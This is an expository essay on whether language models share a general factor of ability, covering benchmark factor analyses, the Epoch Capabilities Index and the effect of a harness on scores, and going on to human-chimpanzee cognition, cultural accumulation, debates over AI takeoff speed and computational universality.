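Researchers look for a general factor in language models by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. Public leaderboards make this easy because they list hundreds of models' scores on the same questions.

### The first studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 models on 27 tasks. Scores on different tasks had a mean correlation of 0.56, but the researchers concluded that the models' abilities are "not monolithic". Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word of a text, together accounted for 82% of the variance. Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests, tended to reason better but predict words worse, which a single ability could not explain. The researchers acknowledged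 that the sample was small and the statistical fit was poor, but a second method better suited to small samples produced much the same three factors.

Three factors do not rule out a general one, because these three were themselves correlated, at between 0.22 and 0.51. How strong a general factor looks also depends on the method. The first principal component is the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance. If n tests have a mean correlation of r, this component must account for at least

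(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

of the variance. For 27 tasks and a mean correlation of 0.56, that is about 58%. Somebody who looked for one dominant dimension in the same data would therefore have found it.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) looked for a general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. All the correlations between tests were positive, with a mean of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower factors beneath it, based on the theory of human abilities, but found only one, which combined reading with knowledge. None of the tests was spatial, so the set was narrower than a typical IQ test, which may have strengthened the general factor. They left open whether the general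 factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning how much a model has already learned.

A general factor is more useful if it predicts something. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models of different sizes that share a training recipe. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance across eight benchmarks, and the first three for about 97%. Within a family, a model's score S on the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of C, the amount of computation its developer used to train it:

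S ≈ θ × log C + ν.

The constants θ and ν differ between families because some recipes turn computation into ability more efficiently. Ruan and colleagues used the components and the results of models weaker than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict how GPT-4 would perform as an agent, carrying out tasks that take many steps. A coherent measure should allow this sort of prediction about different tasks. But this prediction relied on several components, and programming ability mattered most.

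### Larger samples and newer models

Later studies also found a strong first factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor behind the scores of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. The paper treats this partly as a flaw in the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
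|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by one factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% by one component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by one component |

These percentages are not directly comparable. A principal component includes some variance that belongs to only one test, which a common factor leaves out. A short set of similar tests will also produce a high percentage.

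In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures for the answers of more than 4,000 models to individual questions. They preferred one with a general factor and a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks. It scored 0.95 at predicting answers they had held back, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Six unrelated benchmark factors with no general factor also scored 0.95, while the general factor alone scored 0.90. The general factor was useful mainly for explaining why results on different benchmarks correlate, which the unrelated factors could not do.

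Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as AI companies have begun to specialise. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance in scores on four benchmarks. It accounted for 80% among seven models from the following six months, and 64% among four later models, including some trained to reason at length before answering.

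Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a decline. Models released close together also tend to differ less in overall ability, which lowers correlations even if nothing else has changed. When he instead kept earlier models in the sample and added new ones in order of release, the first component explained more than 90% of the variance throughout.

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores on five benchmarks and correlated the remainders. The average correlation was −0.24, which he took as a sign of specialisation underneath the general factor. But all five benchmarks contribute almost equally to this component, so subtracting it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average. Each model's remainders must then add up to about zero, which makes the average correlation about −0.25. The individual correlations are more informative. Competition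 mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), so there may well be two smaller groups of abilities.

### Why the scores might rise together

Older children do better than younger ones at nearly everything, and larger models do better than smaller ones. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.3 among children of the same age. If a researcher tests children of many ages together, and age adds three times as much variance to each test as everything else combined, the correlation rises to (0.3 + 3) / (1 + 3), or about 0.83. A sample that mixes tiny models with huge ones could produce a strong general factor in the same way, so the higher correlations among models do not show that models have more general intelligence than people.

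The correlations shrink but do not disappear when researchers control for model size, which suggests that size is not the whole explanation. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that controlling for the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, reduced the mean correlation between 19 tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Krakauer controlled for release date instead, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Neither control is perfect. Two models with the same number of parameters may have had very different amounts of training, so some of the effect of scale probably remains.

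Kearns calls the dominant factor a proxy for size and proposes a statistical model that removes it. His results suggest that the factor disappeared because he changed the scale of the scores, not because he accounted for size. On raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. He then put the scores on a logistic scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so that going from 98% to 99% can count as much as going from 50% to 67%. On that scale, the largest factor accounted for only 41%, whether or not he included size.

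Kearns also tried to predict how the highest-scoring fifth of models would do on a task he had left out. His average squared error was 3.56 when he used model size alone and 1.47 when he used components from the other tasks. Performance on other tasks therefore contains information that parameter counts do not contain.

Even if scale explained the whole general factor, the factor would still be real. Psychologists comparing children with their classmates have to correct for age, but developers choose how large to make a model. If a larger model built and trained the same way does better at every task, scale is a real common cause of the improvement. Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rose with parameter count very consistently, while the factors specific to two reasoning benchmarks hardly rose at all. Larger models did better on those benchmarks almost entirely because they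 were better in general. But more computation could strengthen one general mechanism or thousands of separate skills, so this evidence doesn't decide between Spearman's theory and Thomson's.

Training data could also produce the correlations. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. If developers use roughly the same mixture of history, mathematics and code, a model that gets more text gets more of each, so its abilities rise together. The shared text alone would not create a correlation, because factor analysis uses only the differences between models. If this explanation is right, the correlations should weaken when developers vary the mixture, for example by training some models mainly on code and others mainly on novels. They should persist if they come instead from a general mechanism that improves with any training.

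Developers also know which benchmarks customers and journalists watch. If a company spends more on all of them, its scores will rise together even if the skills are unrelated. The correlations should then be weaker on tests that developers did not know or care about. Dhar and colleagues report that models that did better on Chollet's ARC puzzles did not always do better on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answer they prefer. This is weak evidence that spending explains the correlations, because people may prefer an answer for its style, and companies compete on LMArena too.

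A last problem is that many models on public leaderboards are near copies, because anyone can download a model, adjust it slightly and submit it under a new name. Suppose a leaderboard contains 100 versions of one strong model and 100 versions of one weak model. Any two tests on which the strong model leads will correlate almost perfectly, and the sample of 200 will look convincing even though it really contains only two cases. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed likely duplicates in several ways, leaving samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 that all gave similar results. They identified duplicates partly by name and parameter count, so some related models probably remained. Ruan and colleagues avoided most of the copies by using only models that had not been modified after their original training, and still found that the first component explained nearly 80% of the variance.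 Duplication makes the results look more certain than they are, but it is unlikely to have created the whole factor.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, turns results on 41 benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together. A model gets a higher ability estimate if it does well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark gets a higher difficulty estimate if able models do badly on it. An average would not work well, because few models have been tested on every benchmark and old benchmarks become too easy.

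This sounds circular, but school examiners use the same approach, called item response theory, to compare students who sat different papers. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is a slope that says how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Suppose that every slope is 1 and three models have these scores:

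| Model | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 50% | not taken |
| B | not taken | 88% | 50% |
| C | not taken | not taken | 73% |

A score of 50% means that a model's ability equals the test's difficulty, 73% means that ability is one unit higher, and 88% means that it is two units higher. Model A's ability therefore equals the difficulty of the medium test, and B is two units above A. B's ability equals the difficulty of the hard test, and C is one unit above B, so C is three units above A. The formula gives this comparison even though A and C have no test in common, and it predicts that A would score 12% on the hard test. Real scores never fit this neatly, so Epoch finds the values that best fit all the results and estimates their uncertainty.

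Epoch AI's ECI scores rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero and the scores don't mean that GPT-6 Astra is a third more capable than GPT-4. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ and objects that the size of its intervals comes from the assumptions of the statistical model. A 15-point rise therefore need not be the same improvement at every level.

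The ECI also assumes that one dimension is enough to describe a model's ability. In the example, suppose the hard test involves interpreting photographs and C's developer trained it mainly on photographs. C would still come out three units above A, although it might do worse than A on both tests that A took. The formula would give each model an overall ability score even if the abilities measured by different tests were unrelated, so the existence of the index is not evidence for a general factor.

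If a single ability explained all benchmark scores, a model's results would agree across subjects apart from random error. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* provides a way to check this. It keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the main index, then re-estimates each model's ability using only one subject, such as mathematics or software engineering. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) found a second component, after the first, that separated Anthropic's Claude models from others. Models that scored high on it were relatively good at acting as agents and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. This looks more like the result of one company's priorities than a basic division between mental abilities.

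### Rating the demands of each task

The ECI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the scores of the models that attempt it. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead rated each question by what it requires. They wrote 18 scales for demands such as reasoning and different kinds of knowledge, and had a language model apply them to questions from 63 tasks. They then estimated what level of each demand each of 15 language models could handle, based on its results.

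Suppose a model can handle reasoning up to level 4 but chemistry only up to level 2. It will probably solve a logic puzzle that needs level 3 reasoning and no chemistry, but fail a question that needs level 4 chemistry and little reasoning. If the two questions are equally hard for models in general, a single difficulty scale gives this model the same predicted chance of success on both.

Zhou and colleagues used these ratings to predict success on individual questions. They predicted it more accurately than programs that worked from the text of the question, especially for tasks and benchmarks that the predictor had not seen. This method comes closer than the ECI to meeting the first demand, because the ratings apply to a new task before any model has tried it and do not change when new models join the sample. But it measures performance as a profile of 18 abilities, on scales that people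 had to choose, and anyone who wants a single number still has to combine them.

### Uneven abilities and the software around a model

A model's abilities can be very uneven even when the general factor (the first component) accounts for 90% of the variance in scores, because a weakness that every model shares, such as the zeros for long-term memory storage, does not affect the factor.

Training may also improve one ability at the expense of another. Hardy and colleagues found that models set up to follow instructions scored much higher on the factor specific to instruction-following. These models also scored lower on the factor for loosely structured reasoning problems, though that relationship was less reliable. Hardy and colleagues suggest that methods for making models obedient may slightly impair flexible reasoning. Their data cannot establish this, since developers who use those methods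 may differ in other ways.

ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's puzzles, shows how much a score can depend on the setup. People can solve all of its interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra from the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

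The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a task and controls what information the model receives at each step. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which it uses for every company's models. The model scored 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing context, the record of earlier steps still available to the model.

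The lower score is better for comparing models, since they all work under the same conditions. The higher score measures a model together with software that helps it keep track of its work. It is more relevant to what an AI system could do in the world, because users can add such software too.

The harness also affects the general factor. If one company builds better software for long tasks and uses it on every benchmark, all its scores on those tasks will rise together. Researchers who treat the model as the test-taker in a factor analysis will attribute the improvement to the model. This is the same mistake as attributing a common factor in school marks to the pupils' brains when differences in attendance caused it.

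### Comparing people and machines

Comparing people and language models on one scale requires measurement invariance, which means that two test-takers of equal ability have the same chance of answering a question correctly, whichever group they belong to. Finding a general factor in each group does not establish this.

Suppose a person and a language model each score 70% on a test that is half arithmetic and half reading clocks. The person gets 50% on arithmetic and 90% on clocks, while the model gets 95% and 45%. If this pattern held for people and models in general, the test would not be invariant.

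To test for invariance, researchers would need many people and many unrelated models to answer the same unpublished questions, with a fixed harness for the models. They would first check whether the same groups of questions correlate in both populations, then whether each question depends on the general factor to the same degree in both, and whether it is equally hard for a person and a model with the same general score. If only some questions passed, researchers could build a common scale from those, but could use it to compare only the abilities those questions test. None of these checks was possible in the factor studies described here, because they used scores from models alone.

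*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* puts people and AI models on the same scales by treating nine human groups, from average people to committees of experts, as additional test-takers. On its scale for fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, AI models have probably passed the average person but not the experts. Four out of ten runs of the calculation gave somewhat different positions for the human groups, which shifted the forecast dates for models overtaking the best group by a few months to a few years.

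Treating the human groups as extra test-takers assumes that a benchmark measures the same ability in people as in models. Nine groups can't test that assumption well, especially as they were chosen to range from less to more expert. Committees of experts will outscore average people on almost any test, so the groups' scores on different benchmarks would rise together even if different abilities were unrelated in individual people.

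## What separates humans from chimpanzees

Nobody has a good common test for people and machines, but the gap in ability between people and chimpanzees is obvious without a test. They share about 95% of their DNA, and a human brain is only about three times as large as a chimpanzee's. Yet only humans prove theorems, smelt iron and land probes on Mars. General intelligence, as a trait of our species, is supposed to explain this gap. Many people treat the gap as a precedent for AI, because a fairly small change to an ape's brain seems to have produced an enormous change in what its descendants could do.

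### The argument from shared subproblems

Bees build hives and beavers build dams by instinct, but a human who has seen both can imagine a huge dam with a honeycomb structure inside it. None of our distant ancestors used calculus or built rocket engines, so natural selection cannot have prepared us for each of these separately. Yet humans are better than chimpanzees at both, which would be an extraordinary coincidence if the two tasks had nothing in common. They presumably share subproblems, and something in the human brain must solve those better than a chimpanzee's brain does.

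Different skills may share subproblems that are hard to see. To an ancient Greek, steering a ship had little to do with forging an anvil, and a good spearman still had to learn the sword. Yet all four skills arguably involve assembling practised chunks of action into longer sequences, which some theories assign to the cerebral cortex. They also involve correcting movements while making them, which is thought to depend on the cerebellum. A species with a better cortex and cerebellum would therefore be better at all four. The differences between humans and chimpanzees certainly go beyond these two, and may include new mechanisms, improvements to old ones and greater brain size.

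Defenders of this argument add that we probably underestimate how much different tasks have in common, because we notice surface differences and know little about the mental work involved. But AI researchers have also overestimated it. They expected some tasks to require general intelligence, and specialised programs later did them.

A machine could be general in this sense and still be weaker than a person. Humans inherited special abilities for running, throwing stones and outwitting each other, and a machine might learn a huge variety of domains without inheriting any such abilities.

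### How far apart two abilities are

The practical question is how close two abilities are, meaning how much a natural design for a machine that can do one task would have to change before it could do the other. A machine that can drive blue cars can almost certainly drive red ones, unless its designers added something to prevent it. A program that plays Tic-Tac-Toe is no closer to recognising pictures of cats than if it had never played. Most disputes are about cases between these extremes, such as whether an excellent engineer must also be good at understanding people.

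One way to measure the distance between two skills is by how much training the first saves on the second. If a program needs 1,000 hours to learn a task from scratch but only 50 after learning a related one, the earlier skill has saved 95% of the training. The saving can differ by direction, since learning physics teaches a good deal of algebra but learning algebra teaches little physics. It also depends on the learner. A program that stores answers in a table saves nothing on any new task, so abilities that are close together for humans may be far apart for a machine.

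Some difficult tasks don't require general intelligence. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 but could do nothing except play Go. It could not have phoned him in the middle of the night to make him play worse the next day, because it could not learn about phones, sleep and people, or make a plan that combined that knowledge.

No physically possible mind is good at everything. A secure hash function, for example, scrambles a string of characters so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the result to the string. If somebody picks a long random string and writes a program that stores it, that program can output the string when given its hash, while a far more intelligent system without access to the program cannot. Humans could still be more general than chimpanzees, just as a cheetah is faster than a tortoise even though no animal is infinitely fast.

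### Specialists against generalists

Many biologists expect minds to consist of specialised mechanisms. For example, birds that hide food have exceptional memories, and homing pigeons are very good at navigation. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) calls this view the adapted intelligence hypothesis and cites the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides for it.

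Tooby and Cosmides argue that a mechanism with no domain-specific content would face too many possibilities. With ten options at each step, there are ten billion possible ten-step plans. An animal that had to consider them all would starve before it chose one. Evolved knowledge of what counts as food, a predator or a relative removes most of the options in advance.

This is a good argument against a mind with no built-in assumptions, and the no-free-lunch theorem supports it. But a learner can start with assumptions that help in many domains, such as that causes come before effects, and learn the rest. A chemist ignores most conceivable reactions because of what earlier chemists discovered, and evolution gave her no knowledge of chemistry. Tooby and Cosmides could reply that she relies on mechanisms that evolved for other purposes. If so, those mechanisms are general in the sense needed here,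 because they work far outside the domains they evolved for.

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on the risks of AI, asks in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* what would follow if generalists were far worse than specialists. He imagines minds with social, spatial and scientific abilities, each scored from 0 to 100, and multiplies the three scores to get a mind's power. Multiplying penalises weaknesses, so it should favour generalists. But suppose that these three designs take equal effort to build:

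| Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

The specialist wins, and connecting specialists might not help, because their abilities could interfere with each other. Armstrong supposes that connecting a social specialist with a spatial one gives scores of 21, 21 and 5, for a power of 2,205, which is less than either specialist had alone.

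The result depends entirely on how much effort each ability is assumed to take. If the same effort produced a generalist with 14 for each ability, its power would be 2,744 and it would beat the specialist. Wei Dai, who has written widely on AI risk, replied to Armstrong that humans can specialise in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering, for which evolution never produced a specialised species. He took this as a sign that building a general intelligence and letting it specialise works well. The reply is weaker for jobs that humans created, because no species could have evolved to program before there were computers. But it does show that one brain design can work for all these fields, and Armstrong accepts that general intelligence is possible.

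The economist Robin Hanson sees a mind as a large collection of small tools and a lot of accumulated content. On this view, a modern engineer can do more than an ape mainly because of what other people taught her. The best reply is that chimpanzees raised or kept among humans encounter some of the same content but absorb very little of it. Hanson can answer that learning from others is one more tool. But if people acquire most of their other tools by using that one, it fills much of the role his opponents assign to general intelligence.

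### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

Herrmann and colleagues compared these explanations by giving the same tests to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in Indonesia and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children had been talking for about a year but would not start school for years. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as it moved or judging which of two amounts was larger. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have had a similar lead on both kinds of task.

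| Correct responses (%) | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Pointing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

The children did as well as the chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored about twice as high on social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have specialised skills for learning from and communicating with others, and that children use these skills to acquire most other human abilities from their culture. They call this the cultural intelligence hypothesis. It implies that a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills.

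Learning from a demonstration, a single task with three trials, accounts for nearly half of the social difference. The overall social score is the average of three scales, and this task makes up one of them by itself. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20. The children also did better on three of the four tasks about causes. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the special human ability may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

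The tie on physical tasks is also weaker evidence against general intelligence than it looks. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, so the toddlers matched animals about four times their age. Most of the tests measured what the children and apes could already do, which Chollet distinguishes from the efficiency of acquiring new skills. A child with a much better general ability to learn might still have had too little time to learn much about sticks and cups.

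Results from other animals raise doubts about how much these tests can detect. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find results largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar match for ravens. If monkeys, ravens and apes all get similar scores, the tests may miss whatever has the largest effect on what a species can eventually learn. Dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. Skill with human social cues is evidently not enough for a species to build a civilisation, though the tests that dogs pass may have little to do with copying techniques.

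### General factors and brain size across species

*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews the evidence for a general factor in animals. *General intelligence is a source of individual differences between species* (Woodley of Menie, Fernandes and colleagues, 2017) summarises the findings as a paradox. General factors appear among individuals in several species and in comparisons between whole species, but analyses that mix the two levels give ambiguous results.

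A general factor can exist within each of two species even if neither species is better than the other at every test. Within each species, healthy individuals may do better than sick ones at every test, which produces a general factor. But one species may still be better at remembering places and the other at reading social signals.

*General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution* (Shuker, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) objects that general intelligence in this sense is a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait, so it does not justify conclusions about how the mind evolved. *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence* (Arden and Zietsch, 2017) raises a similar objection. Human test scores present the same problem, since Thomson's many small elements could produce the same correlations as a single ability. A general factor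 among rats or macaques therefore cannot show that human ancestors gained more of some general mechanism.

One physical difference between humans and chimpanzees is brain size. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* describes how brains in our lineage roughly tripled in size over the last few million years, despite serious drawbacks that included changes to the female pelvis to allow the birth of babies with large heads. It covers two explanations in which growth in brain size leads to further growth. In the Machiavellian explanation, as some individuals get better at outwitting their rivals, the rivals have to become cleverer too. In the cultural explanation, which the anthropologist Joseph Henrich has done much to develop, a larger stock of useful knowledge favours better learners, who then add to the stock.

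Neither explanation follows from brain size alone. Elephants have larger brains than we do. Primates with a relatively larger neocortex tend to live in larger groups, but we can't infer from this correlation which skills the extra tissue supports.

A comparison of two orangutan species suggests that cultural learning and general ability may not be competing explanations. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) tested Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, and the more solitary Bornean ones. Both groups lived in zoos under similar conditions, and the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. The researchers propose that selection for learning from others also improves learning alone. The Sumatrans were also more cautious and better at restraining themselves, so social learning may not be the cause, and a comparison of two species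 cannot rule out other differences between them. But if the explanation is right, selection for learning from others could have produced a broader ability to learn.

### Two ways to cross a threshold

One explanation for the gap between humans and chimpanzees is that a new mechanism, or a combination of improvements, let human brains learn many more kinds of things. Some people identify this mechanism with universality, the ability to carry out any computation. Another explanation is that individual brains changed only modestly, but people began to accumulate culture faster than they lost it.

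The cultural account has a threshold that depends on how accurately each generation copies skills from the last. If each generation has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill will survive for about 10 generations on average. At 95% it will survive for about 20, so a modest improvement in copying doubles its lifetime.

New skills also build on old ones. Let S be the number of skills in a population, c the chance of passing each one on, b the number of new skills that each existing skill inspires per generation, and a the number that people invent from nothing. Then

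S in the next generation = (c + b) × S + a.

If c + b is less than 1, the number of skills levels off at a / (1 − c − b). If it is more than 1, the number grows without limit. Suppose that a is 1 and b is 0.04:

| Chance of passing on a skill | Eventual number of skills |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 17 |
| 94% | 50 |
| 95% | 100 |
| 97% | no limit, growing by about 1% per generation |

The threshold in this model is 96%, where new skills based on old ones exactly replace those that people forget. A species at 95% and a species at 97% would have almost identical brains, and a psychologist might not be able to tell them apart by testing individuals at birth. After enough generations, the species at 95% would still have 100 skills, while the species at 97% would have millions. The numbers are invented and no real culture grows without limit, but the model shows how a small change in individuals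 could cause a large change in what a population can do.

The threshold here is a property of a population, whereas in the mechanism account it is a property of the individual brain. Each account could be true of a different stage. People with brains much like ours lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed, so the steps from farming to spaceflight were mainly cultural. But chimpanzees never took those steps, so something about human brains must have made them possible.

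### Would the jump recur in AI?

Paul Christiano argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that the human case tells us little about whether AI will improve suddenly. Chimpanzees evolved to survive and reproduce, which had little to do with designing technology or passing on knowledge, so there may have been simple changes that would have made them much better at both but that evolution did not favour. The benefits of sharing knowledge also go largely to the group and its descendants, while selection acts mostly on individuals. Once circumstances changed and these abilities began to help individuals, the abilities could improve very quickly.

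On Christiano's account, human technology advanced suddenly because evolution had improved our ancestors' underlying abilities without selecting for technology. Similarly, a physicist who takes up abstract algebra after years of research may seem to leap ahead of other beginners if we measure only her algebra, although her mathematical ability grew steadily while she studied something else. AI developers select for usefulness all along, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more smoothly. By the same reasoning, if somebody bred monkeys for thousands of generations and always chose those that had made the most progress towards technology, their descendants should progress more steadily than our ancestors did.

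Christiano's smooth path would still be fast by ordinary standards. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as Hanson's successor in defending gradual progress, but says he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about sudden advances in AI, objected that this reasoning explains why AI might differ from evolution but doesn't show that AI progress will be smooth. He argued that natural selection can have added only a limited number of genes between apes and humans, so some fairly small changes to a brain must greatly widen what it can learn. He also denied that having nearly all of a technology brings nearly all of its effects, writing that chimpanzees have at least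 95% of our "brain tech" but far less than 10% of our effect on the environment.

Yudkowsky's point about genes shows that generality can increase suddenly, and Christiano's argument allows for that. They disagree about whether developers will find such a change early, while its effects are still small, or late. Yudkowsky accepts that progress in generality should look at least somewhat different if people are aiming for it, and that AI systems had already become broad in a shallow way that animals never were.

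Developers can also overlook a useful approach for a long time. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized simple neural networks in a 1969 book, many researchers dismissed the approach, which later became the basis of modern AI. If computing power gets cheaper in the meantime, a late discovery may have a much larger effect than an early one. Developers can also train only on what they can measure. GPT-3 learned to predict text, and its other abilities were by-products, much as mathematics was a by-product of whatever our ancestors evolved to do. But developers then choose which models to improve based on how useful they are, a correction that evolution lacked.

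In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope rejects a more specific version of the analogy: evolution produced human learning, which then gained abilities far faster than evolution could add them, and training an AI will likewise produce an inner learning process that outruns the training. There is good reason to doubt that the cultural threshold would recur in AI. Most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies, so a species gains enormously once its members can copy each other well. Developers can already copy everything a model has learned, without error, and they train language models on text that contains much of human culture, so these models start with knowledge that took humans thousands of generations to accumulate.

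### Why one case cannot decide

The three accounts make different predictions about events that nobody has observed. If the jump came mainly from a new mechanism, people who grew up with very little culture should still learn many more kinds of things than chimpanzees do. If it came mainly from culture, those people should be much closer to apes in what they can learn, and whole populations should lose skills when they become too small or isolated to pass them on. If Christiano is right, a species that evolved under steady selection for technology should show no jump. Raising children without culture would be unethical, and nobody can rerun the evolution of apes with different selection pressures.

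The course of human evolution fits all three. Human ancestors acquired larger brains, language, longer childhoods and a greater reliance on tools over the same few million years. Only one species has achieved spaceflight, so every uniquely human feature is perfectly correlated with it. The sample is also biased, because only a species that made the jump could ask why it happened. We would find exactly one such jump in our own past however rare or difficult they are.

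AI researchers can separate some of these causes because they can change one thing at a time. They could train the same design on increasing amounts of human knowledge, or give different designs the same knowledge, and measure how much training each system then needs to learn unfamiliar tasks. If a small design change suddenly reduced the training needed across many unrelated domains, that would support the idea of a central mechanism. If the training needed fell steadily as the knowledge increased, that would favor the cultural account, at least for machines of that kind.

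## Universality in computation and in minds

One proposed explanation for the gap between humans and chimpanzees is that human brains acquired universality, the ability to run any program. Universality is a real threshold in computing, at least. Mathematicians can say exactly what a machine needs to cross it, which is very little.

### The threshold in computing

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. Suppose a machine with three states has to check whether brackets match, as in (()). It may have read one, two, three or four opening brackets, so at least two of these four counts must leave it in the same state. If those counts are two and four, the machine will either accept both (()) and (((()) or reject both, although only the first has matching brackets. A machine with more states can handle deeper nesting, but it will still fail at some depth.

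A counter solves the problem. The machine adds one for each opening bracket and subtracts one for each closing bracket. It approves the string if the count never falls below zero and ends at zero. A machine with one counter still cannot run every program, but Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that a machine with two counters can, if the counters can hold numbers of any size.

The machine stores several numbers in one. The number 72 is 2³ × 3², so it can stand for the pair 3 and 2. Doubling it gives 144, or 2⁴ × 3², which stands for 4 and 2. The machine doubles the first counter by repeatedly subtracting one from it and adding two to the second. Using more primes lets it store more numbers, and a few numbers are enough to represent everything in a computer's memory.

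Alan Turing described a universal machine in 1936. It follows a fixed list of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. If the tape contains a description of another machine, the universal machine can imitate that machine step by step. All universal machines can therefore compute the same things.

Some universal systems are very simple. Rule 110 updates a row of black and white cells. A white cell turns black if its right-hand neighbour is black, a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black, and every other cell stays as it is. With a suitable starting pattern, Rule 110 can run any program. So can a computer with a single instruction, which subtracts one stored number from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is zero or less. The writer Gwern Branwen's *‘computability’ directory* lists papers that find similar power in billiards and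 in the automation rules of Jira, a task-tracking program.

Universality does not guarantee speed. To store the number 100 as a power of two, a two-counter machine has to count to 2¹⁰⁰, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

It also assumes unlimited memory, which no physical object has. Strictly speaking, a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory is a finite-state machine with about 2^(128 billion) states, and it would fail to match brackets nested deeply enough. People who call a laptop or a brain universal mean that it could run any program if somebody kept adding memory.

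### Ruthenis's argument

Thane Ruthenis, who works on AI alignment, argues in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023) that a system either has general intelligence or does not, and that one that has it works in a fundamentally different way. He cites Turing completeness, another name for universality, as a precedent for an important ability being all or nothing. He also cites probability theory to argue that there may be only one correct way to do something, because a few simple requirements on reasoning determine all the theory's rules.

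Ruthenis next argues that human thought is universal. In his view, people can model any mathematical object, and they cope with complexity by grouping parts into wholes that follow their own rules. For example, they treat a long series of chess moves as a strategy and a mass of traders as a market. He reasons that if mathematics can describe everything in the universe, humans can understand any system. He considers our limited working memory only a quantitative obstacle, since we can use pen and paper.

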